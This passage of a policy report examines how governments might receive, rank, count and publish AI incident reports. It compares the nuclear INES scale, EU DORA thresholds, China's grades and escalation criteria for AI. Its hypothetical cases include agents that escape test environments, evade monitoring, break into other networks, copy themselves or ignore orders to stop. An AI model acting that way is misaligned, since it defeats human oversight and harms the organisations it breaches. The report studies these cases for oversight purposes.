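The delay should be shorter for the chatbot than for the agent. If the chatbot is still encouraging self-harm, its users are in danger, and a warning would help them more than it would help an attacker, so the regulator could name the product before the company has a fix. Ordinary people can do little to protect themselves from the agent, and an early description of its escape route could help someone repeat the escape.

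The company that the agent broke into needs to know immediately what the agent took and whether the agent still has access. The company should not have to wait for the fix or the summary, and a report to a state agency does not give it this information.

The chatbot case needs more care with personal details. Lambert's team identified crashes in Tesla's redacted reports by comparing the city, month, vehicle and time with local news stories. Someone could identify a chatbot user the same way from an age, a town and the date of a hospital stay. A public summary should therefore leave out the age and give only the country and the quarter of the year. It should also leave out the method of self-harm, because describing it could encourage imitation.

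Aggregate data are more useful for chatbots than for agents. With thousands of cases and a known number of users, readers could compare chatbots fairly without seeing any conversations. They would learn very little from a table of three agent escapes, so the public summary of each case matters more for agents.

Someone also has to decide what stays secret and for how long. Tesla's reports suggest that some companies will withhold everything they can if the developer decides. Some states' data-breach laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from disclosure, and Wei and Heim describe how companies there kept quiet even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law could set a publication date in advance, require the developer to justify each deletion it requests, and have the regulator rule on those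 requests before that date.

Near misses may need different treatment from incidents that harmed someone. If an agent escapes but stays within its developer's network and does no damage, the public summary could leave out the company's name, as ASRS leaves out the pilot's. Other developers would still learn which control failed. If the agent breaks into another organisation, the victim can publish its own account, so there is much less reason to withhold the developer's name.

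## Severity scales, escalation and counting repeated events

A regulator has to decide which reports to read first before it decides which to publish. On the same morning it might receive a rejected applicant's complaint about a hiring tool, a report that a chatbot's user is in hospital, and a developer's notice that an agent got into another company's network.

A reporting threshold determines which events a company must report to the authority, and the AI laws define these thresholds at length. An escalation threshold determines which reports the authority passes on to senior officials, specialists or other governments. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response.

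The threshold for reporting an event should be lower than the threshold for acting on it, because a company knows only its own case, while the authority can compare it with others. The authority can also return to a report it set aside, but it can't review an event that no one reported.

### Why deaths and money are not enough

Suppose the authority ranks reports by deaths and then by financial loss. An agent under test enters a hospital's network and gains the ability to switch off patient monitors, but an engineer happens to notice and stops it. Nobody dies and the hospital loses no money, so the report ranks below one about a shop's chatbot that wrongly promised a customer a $400 refund. Giving deaths more weight would not change the ranking, because the hospital incident caused none.

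Scales of actual harm also tend to put most events in the lowest categories. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of self-driving vehicle incidents counted as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial", so weighting incidents by severity revealed little.

More detailed ratings help to some extent. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, the data source for *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), rates ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Each kind is rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. A serious privacy breach can therefore get a high rating even if nobody died. But ratings are not very reliable. Gomez and colleagues cite a test in which a language model and human raters disagreed about severity 20% of the time, and they consider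 this too often for decisions about escalation.

A near miss needs a separate rating for potential harm. This is hard to judge because almost any failure could have ended in disaster with enough bad luck, and a company can just as easily insist that nothing would have happened.

### The nuclear scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) takes into account which safeguards failed. It dates from 1990 and has seven levels, from an anomaly at level 1 to a major accident, such as Chernobyl, at level 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

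Assessors consider radiation that reached people or the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and failures in the layers of safety systems. An event can receive a rating for failed safety layers alone. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. It is rated level 3, although it would score zero on a scale based on deaths. Level 3 is the highest rating for failed safety layers without actual consequences, and the limit is lower for facilities that could never cause a large accident.

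The same approach would separate two AI near misses that look similar in a report. If an agent tries a forbidden command and the system blocks it, one safeguard has worked and the others remain intact. If an agent leaves its test environment, evades monitoring and gets past another company's defences, three safeguards have failed and little remains to prevent harm except the agent's own aims.

This approach would be harder to apply to AI, though. Nuclear engineers design and document their safety layers before a plant starts up, whereas AI developers have no agreed list of safeguards. Two AI safeguards may also fail together, for example if both are monitors that run on the same model.

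INES is meant to inform the public, and its levels do not determine when one country must warn another. Gomez and colleagues explain that a convention adopted after Chernobyl requires countries to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild.

### Numerical limits in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures. To count as major under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a failure must affect a critical service and normally exceed at least two of six limits.

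| Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with; more than 10% of average daily transactions, by number or value; or any client or firm of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or a likely breach of regulatory requirements or material loss of clients |
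| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for systems behind critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data | A loss or corruption of data, or a leak, that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulation |
| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

Requiring an incident to exceed two limits keeps one unusual figure from turning a small fault into a major incident. As an exception for potential harm, a successful, malicious intrusion that "may result in data losses" is major by itself. It's unclear whether this exception would cover an AI agent that broke into a bank to cheat on a test, since nobody intended any harm.

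DORA also counts small recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

Suppose a faulty update stops a bank's payment service for an hour in March. It affects 60,000 of the bank's million clients and costs €70,000. In June the same fault affects 50,000 other clients and costs €40,000. Neither failure exceeds any reporting limit, but together they affect 110,000 clients and cost €110,000, so the bank has to report them.

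A similar rule for AI could catch a chatbot fault that harms a few people at a time. The word "apparent" is useful because the company does not have to prove the cause first. But each company would check only its own incidents, so the rule would not help fifty employers notice that they share a biased hiring tool.

### China's grades and deadlines

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades, and exceeding one of the limits for a grade is enough to place an incident in it. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) gives examples of these limits.

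| Grade | Critical infrastructure stops completely | People whose data is lost | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 6 hours or more | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) |
| Major | 1 hour or more | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | 10 minutes or more | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Less | Fewer | Less |

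The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, as translated by China Law Library, require organisations to report only incidents in the top three grades. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, bodies under the central government have two, and other network operators have four. If an incident in the top two grades involves critical infrastructure, the authority that receives the report has half an hour to pass it to the national level.

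The first report may cover only basic facts. The remaining details must follow promptly, according to Mayer Brown, or within 24 hours, according to China Law Library. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident is resolved. A company that took proper precautions and reported on time may receive a lower penalty or none.

These rules cover some AI failures, although they weren't written for them. DLA Piper (2025) describes a reportable event as one that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and the possible causes include software defects. An AI system that shuts down part of a power grid would qualify if the outage lasted long enough, and an AI agent's break-in would qualify if the damage to the victim exceeded a limit. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages self-harm probably would not qualify, because it harms people and leaves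 the network intact. China had no separate duty to report AI incidents as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues tried to design escalation rules specifically for AI. They collected 27 candidate criteria from SB 53, the AI Act, the Code of Practice and incident rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and were practical to assess with limited information. They dropped intent, for instance, because investigators rarely know it early, and because the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

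The result is a flowchart with eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause? If this is uncertain, the case stays open while someone gathers evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? The flowchart excludes no field.
3. Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? A yes to any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
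4. Does the incident share a root cause with an earlier one? If so, assessors add the harm together. The earlier incident must fall within about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the harm reached several countries, or does containing it require action abroad? If so, escalate.
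7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, from a failure that could recur elsewhere? If so, send an alert.

The immediate triggers resemble the World Health Organization's short list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must always report. Drug regulators also review certain reactions regardless of how many are reported. For permanent harm, assessors assume the worst case that fits the first report and revise that assessment later, because downgrading a case too early may mean missing the only chance to act.

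Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The tests also exposed weaknesses in the severity scale. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made sexualised deepfakes at a rate of about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Neither this case nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any one category, because the upper levels are designed for tangible damage and scores in different categories don't add up. The scale also makes no allowance for victims who are children. Both cases were escalated because the harm crossed borders. (Elsewhere, the paper credits the severity check with catching the deepfakes once their harm was added together.)

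It is harder to understand why Gomez and colleagues discarded the test of a military targeting system as out of scope. Their flowchart excludes no field, and they thought the test would have been the most severe incident of the ten.

Chatbots present another problem because a product used worldwide will always meet the sixth criterion. Constant escalation would be useless, so Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when harm rises above an agreed baseline. For example, if 0.07% of users normally show signs of a crisis, the trigger might be 0.1%. At present, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

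### Sorting three reports

A receiving authority could combine these ideas in a short procedure.

| Step | Information needed | How a wrong label sends the report astray |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check a list of events that a specialist must read the same day | What the system did, in plain facts | A break-in filed as an "outage" never reaches the specialist |
| 2. Rate actual harm, by type | Injuries, losses, effects on rights | A hospital stay filed as a "user complaint" looks minor |
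| 3. Rate potential harm | Which safeguards failed, which remained, and whether the weakness is fixed | "Contained" closes a case whose cause is still there |
| 4. Look for related reports | Product, version, apparent cause, dates | Two names for one tool keep related reports apart |
| 5. Choose who investigates, and set a date to rate it again | The results so far | "Technical fault" sends discrimination to an engineer |

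**The hiring tool.** A rejected applicant's complaint isn't on the list for same-day reading, and its actual harm is one lost chance of an interview, with no proof that the tool was responsible. Whether the authority takes it further depends on the fourth step. If the authority finds a dozen complaints about the same tool, used by several employers, it has a reason to request selection rates and involve a discrimination specialist. To link the complaints, it needs the tool's name, which the applicant may not know. If she writes only "the company's website", the authority should ask the employer for the name before filing the complaint away.

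The chatbot report belongs on the list if a hospital stay followed encouragement of self-harm, but the developer or the family may know about only one of these events. The actual harm is serious. To assess the potential harm, the authority needs to know whether the chatbot offered crisis support and whether the same version is still in use, because other users could be in danger that day. The most damaging label for the cause would be "pre-existing condition", because the chatbot may have contributed even if the user was already ill. The cause should stay open until a clinician has read the transcript.

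The agent's break-in would rank lowest if the authority looked only at actual harm. The list prevents that, and the failed safeguards give the break-in a high rating for potential harm. The authority must then find out whether the developer can still stop the agent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "deviation" for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. An agent that its developer shut down within an hour would fit this definition, but one that had copied itself to unknown computers would not. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the first case would probably lead to an alert and the second to immediate escalation.

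Labelling the break-in only as a security incident, as OpenAI at first largely did with the Hugging Face breach, could mean that AI specialists don't see the report. The authority should therefore send the report to both security and AI specialists, and compare it with earlier disturbances inside the developer's own network.

### One incident or thousands

The fourth step depends on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues raise as an open problem. The answer can greatly change a total. For their estimates about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composite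 accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

How to count repeated events depends on what the count is for. An engineer needs one incident per fault, because one repair should end all the cases. A court needs to count the people affected, because each may have a separate claim. To judge severity, the authority has to add up the cases, or a fault that slightly injures a thousand people will never seem urgent. The reporting deadline should run from the first case, since otherwise a company could restart it with each new victim.

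One record can serve all these purposes if it describes the fault once and lists each case under it with its date. Deciding which cases belong together is difficult. If "the model made something up" counts as a root cause, a false legal citation and a wrong drug dose become part of the same incident, which never ends. But if every version of a model counts separately, a fault that persists through ten versions becomes ten small incidents.

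Time limits can also separate incidents that share a cause. Suppose a chatbot fault contributes to two hospital stays 120 days apart. DORA's six-month rule would allow them to be merged, but Gomez and colleagues' longest window would not. Rare, severe harms need a longer window than common ones. It would be simpler to keep the record open until the company has shown that its repair works. If the fault then returns, it should count as a new incident, because the repair has failed.

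The authority should decide which cases belong together, because companies can benefit from grouping them in a particular way. A company gains by combining cases into one report if regulators or journalists compare developers by their number of incidents, and by splitting them up if each incident has to exceed a limit. The company can still supply the apparent cause, the version and the dates.

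## One reporting system, several, or a shared point of entry

In California, reports about frontier models go to the disaster agency, chatbot statistics go to the suicide prevention office, and nobody has to report a biased hiring tool. A government that wanted to hear about all three could build one reporting system or a separate system for each kind of harm. It could also build a federated system, in which several agencies receive reports but share a form, case numbers and rules for forwarding reports.

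### The case for each design

The best argument for one system is that the same office would see small and large failures together. Suppose three products run on the same model. A shopping assistant keeps buying things after its owner tells it to stop, an office assistant keeps deleting files after a similar instruction, and a test agent at the developer keeps working after an engineer orders it to halt. If these reports went to a consumer agency, a data protection authority and a disaster agency, each would see one odd event. A single office could notice that the model ignores orders to stop. With one system, a company also couldn't claim that its incident was another agency's responsibility.

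Supporters of separate systems can reply that the recipients of reports need different skills, powers and levels of secrecy. A single office that could demand an employer's hiring records, read an intrusion log and protect a chatbot user's private conversations would probably end up with a separate department for each task.

A federated design is meant to keep specialist agencies while still linking related reports. Each agency holds its own files but enters a few facts in a common index, such as the model, version, dates and type of failure. If three agencies each received a report about the same model not stopping when ordered to, the index would show all three, although none of the agencies could open the others' files. This works only if the agencies fill in the index promptly and use the same name for the same model.

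### Why learning and punishment rarely share a system

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries and found that reporting systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually require opposite choices. To learn, an agency needs people to volunteer mistakes that nobody else saw, and they are more willing to do so if the agency can't punish them. To hold companies responsible, it needs compulsory reports and the power to act on them. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals might need several systems, each with one goal.

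Aviation has taken this approach furthest. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers, technicians and airport staff. NASA runs the best-known one. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. So a mechanic who admits to a mistake deals with a different institution from an airline that loses an aircraft.

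Pesticide reporting is closer to a federated design. Pesticides can harm the people who spray them as well as people who eat the crops, so no single group sees all the damage. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals all contribute information. Most state governments pass it on to several federal agencies, and some of it reaches UN bodies. Wei and Heim count five levels of reporting, with local systems feeding the ones above. They expect AI's supply chains and harms to be at least as complicated. They give no figures for how many pesticide reports get lost on the way, so we can't judge from this example how well the system works.

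The conflict has much more to do with what the recipient can do with a report than with how serious the event was. Wei and Heim note that near misses and actual harm often go through the same system. One office could therefore receive both kinds of report if it kept candid reports away from the people who impose fines. European aviation partly does this by combining compulsory reporting with protection from punishment.

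Wei and Heim also suggest that few systems accept both safety and rights incidents because people, not machines, used to commit most rights violations. So the separation may be more of a habit than a lesson from failed attempts to combine the two. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, since it covers both in one definition, but it is too early to tell whether its reporting duty for high-risk systems works.

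### The hybrid proposal

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and proposed a national framework with three channels:

- mandatory reports, which companies must send about defined incidents
- voluntary reports, from organisations and professionals, about incidents outside the legal duty
- citizen reports, from the public, journalists and watchdog groups

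Under the proposed "federated" framework, one authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies would adapt them. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

Their main evidence for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system asked only for the most serious events, such as deaths and permanent injuries. That probably explains part of the gap, but a ratio of more than 60 to 1 is hard to explain by this difference alone.

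Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with helping to make surgery safer. Hospitals reported 25 operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body in 2002 and 17 in 2003, after the state introduced new protocols. But with numbers this small, a drop of eight could easily be due to chance.

Dixon and Frase's evidence for common rules is more convincing. More than half of US states require hospitals to report events based on a standard national list, but many states have added, removed or reworded items, so the results can't be combined into reliable national figures. The same problem could arise under Dixon and Frase's own proposal, which would let each agency adapt the minimum requirements. The core fields have to be identical everywhere, and agencies should only be able to add to them.

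Wei and Heim's finding is compatible with the hybrid, since both papers favour several channels. But Dixon and Frase would usually send voluntary reports to a government agency or a professional group. If that agency can also fine the company, the voluntary channel could receive almost no reports. The hybrid would work better if voluntary reports went to a body like NASA, with no power to punish.

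### A central office in Britain

The UK leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, each in its own field. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane argues that some of these regulators will collect reports of some incidents but will probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. The paper's list of likely gaps includes discrimination, agents that pursue the wrong goals, and AI companions that give dangerous advice, so it covers all three of the earlier cases.

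Shaffer Shane recommends that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology take three steps:

1. Set up reporting for the government's own use of AI, for example when a system wrongly stops someone's benefits. The government could add this to an existing standard under which public bodies describe their algorithms.
2. Ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are.
3. Build a team that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

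The team would start with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect every regulator's reports. This approach is cautious because the government would learn how many reports to expect before it promised to handle all of them. The central record would still depend on regulators to notice and forward incidents, which may be hardest for the new harms that worry Shaffer Shane most.

### The EU's single entry point

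In late 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a single place to report digital incidents. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act's dates. A company hit by one cyberattack may currently have to notify several authorities under several laws. It would instead file through one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, under a principle that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". The authorities that receive the reports would keep their roles and powers, according to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's files.

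National governments have since rewritten the plan. In their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected that companies trust their national response teams, which take reports and also help victims of an attack. Most companies operate in only one or a few countries, so an EU portal would add a layer of reporting for them without removing any. The governments also warned that a store of weaknesses from 27 countries would attract attackers. They wanted to align forms and deadlines first and to limit the EU's role to an information website.

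The Commission had already answered some of this in February, when it told governments that the portal could work without storing reports centrally and could connect to existing national platforms. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, welcomed the idea of a single entry point but worried that putting it at EU level could weaken operators' ties with their authorities.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, sided largely with the six.

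| | Commission's proposal | Council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where a company reports | One EU portal | A national entry point in each country |
| ENISA's role | Runs the portal | Runs an information site that accepts no reports, and helps countries connect their systems |
| Who receives the report | The authorities named in each law | The same authorities |
| Laws covered | Cybersecurity (NIS2), data protection (GDPR), finance (DORA), digital identity (eIDAS) and critical services (CER) | The same five, as of May 2026 |
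| Incident reports under the AI Act | Not included | Not included as of May 2026 |

The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May has two features that would be useful for reporting AI incidents. A single national notification would reach every relevant authority, and companies covered by the cybersecurity rules could also use the entry point to report near misses voluntarily. By June, the governments had added an optional open-source tool from ENISA for countries that don't want to build their own, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026).

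*Regulatory Simplification*, a commentary by the telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included" in the Commission's plan. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE has asked lawmakers to add it in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). The title of a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended but doesn't show whether the change concerns incident reports.

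None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament's negotiations because of disagreements within its largest political group.

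If the AI Act stays outside the national entry point, companies will still have to report some failures twice. Suppose that in 2028 an energy company uses a hiring tool it built itself, and a bad update exposes applicants' files and causes the tool to reject older people. The company would report the exposed files through the national entry point and the discrimination separately to the market surveillance authority. Nothing in the plan would connect the two reports.

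### What divides the designs

#### Staff and money

The best cost figures come from *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a European Commission presentation to national governments. The Commission expected the EU portal to cost €6 million to develop, plus €500,000 for each law added later, and to need eight staff for maintenance. A national platform would usually cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, together they would spend about €4 million to €40 million and need 54 to 108 staff.

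The Commission was defending its own plan, and some countries already have platforms. But its national figures were for platforms that cover only two or three laws. The comparison suggests that one portal needs fewer people to maintain it, though it might not be cheaper to build. The Commission estimates that adding the AI Act to an EU portal would cost about half a million euros. The Council's version has no EU portal, so each country would have to adapt its own.

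These staff would keep the software running but would not do the harder job of reading the reports. The FDA's old databases cost roughly $6 per report. A small AI office should expect to pay more, because it would need a secure database and trained specialists even if it received only twenty reports a year. Agencies therefore have a good reason to share software and technical experts, whichever agency makes the decisions.

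Many governments have little reporting capacity to share. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum also warns that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. For example, a portal can deliver a report of an escaped agent within minutes to an office where nobody knows how to respond.

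#### Duplicate duties

In US cybersecurity, each agency writes its own incident reporting rules. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies, and some of the requirements duplicate each other. Dixon and Frase list deadlines of one hour for civilian federal agencies, 36 hours for banks and 72 hours for credit unions. Every extra form takes time from the people trying to stop the attack, and the burden can discourage reporting.

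A common form would remove much of this work without merging any agencies. The Council's May text also avoids duplicate reports. If a manufacturer's report under the EU's product cybersecurity law contains what NIS2 requires, it counts as the NIS2 report too. A developer's report about an AI agent could count under several AI laws in the same way.

Common deadlines are more contentious. DIGITALEUROPE wants companies to send the main report within 72 hours of confirming an incident. That would spare authorities some false alarms, but it would also let a company put off the deadline by continuing to investigate, allowing waits like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach. Requiring a short first notice once a company reasonably suspects an incident, then a fuller report by a common deadline, would reduce duplication without allowing that delay.

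Combining channels could also discourage voluntary reports. The Frontier Model Forum advises against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. If reporting a near miss through a shared portal starts a legal deadline, the developer may not volunteer the next one. Before anyone submits a report, the portal should show who will receive it and what they may do with it.

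#### Harm that never reaches the top of the list

A single reporting system could neglect less dramatic cases even if its staff ranked every report correctly. Suppose an office can investigate 60 incidents a year and takes the most severe first. Each year it receives 40 reports of escaped agents, 30 of hospital stays linked to chatbots and 20 of biased hiring tools. The first two groups would fill its capacity, so it would never investigate a hiring tool, although the tools may affect far more people. To prevent this, the office would have to reserve some of its investigators for discrimination cases.

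A separate agency provides that protection automatically, but only if lawmakers create one and direct reports to it, which they often don't. Dixon and Frase criticise a US advisory committee for proposing to send reports of the most concrete and severe harms, such as deaths and substantial injuries, to existing regulators. The proposal would leave out discrimination, and incidents that belonged to no particular regulator could be lost.

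An agency that mostly handles everyday complaints can also neglect warnings of catastrophic harm. If a consumer agency had 50,000 complaints about chatbot subscriptions and one report of an AI agent behaving unusually, it might file that report under "technical fault". Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems.

#### Reports lost on the way

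Any design with several recipients can lose reports between them. If each transfer succeeds 95% of the time, about one in seven reports that need three transfers will be lost.

The US National Response Center, which the Coast Guard runs, takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff send each report to the right agency. Having one place to call reduces the number of transfers. This suits events that are easy to recognise, but an AI incident is harder to route because "the system gave strange results" could describe discrimination, a software bug or an attack.

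Copying a report to every relevant authority, as the Council's national entry points would do, avoids passing it from one agency to the next. But sending the details of an agent's escape to five agencies instead of one adds four places where they could leak. The entry point could instead send everyone the index entry and give the full report only to those who need it. The office that first received the report should keep the case open until another agency confirms that it has taken over. California's disaster agency may pass on the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not require it to, so a report could stop there.

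The biggest loss of reports may happen before any government is involved. Wei and Heim cite a European poll of consumers who reported problems with a product, in which 81% went to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority (some contacted more than one). If people treat chatbots and hiring tools the same way, a government portal will receive few of their complaints, however well it is designed. Companies would have to recognise the serious ones and forward them.

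### Which governments have published what they received

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a record of the reports received under a general AI incident law. The US register of automated-driving crashes covers only vehicles. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, the same day reporting begins in New York and Illinois. In Europe, outsiders know about OpenAI's reports to the AI Office mainly through the press.

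The evidence for each design therefore comes from reporting systems for hospitals, aircraft, pesticides and cyberattacks. Governments could start to fill this gap by publishing how many AI incident reports arrived through each channel, how many they passed to another agency, and how many of those the other agency confirmed receiving. They could do this without naming a company or revealing a technical secret.
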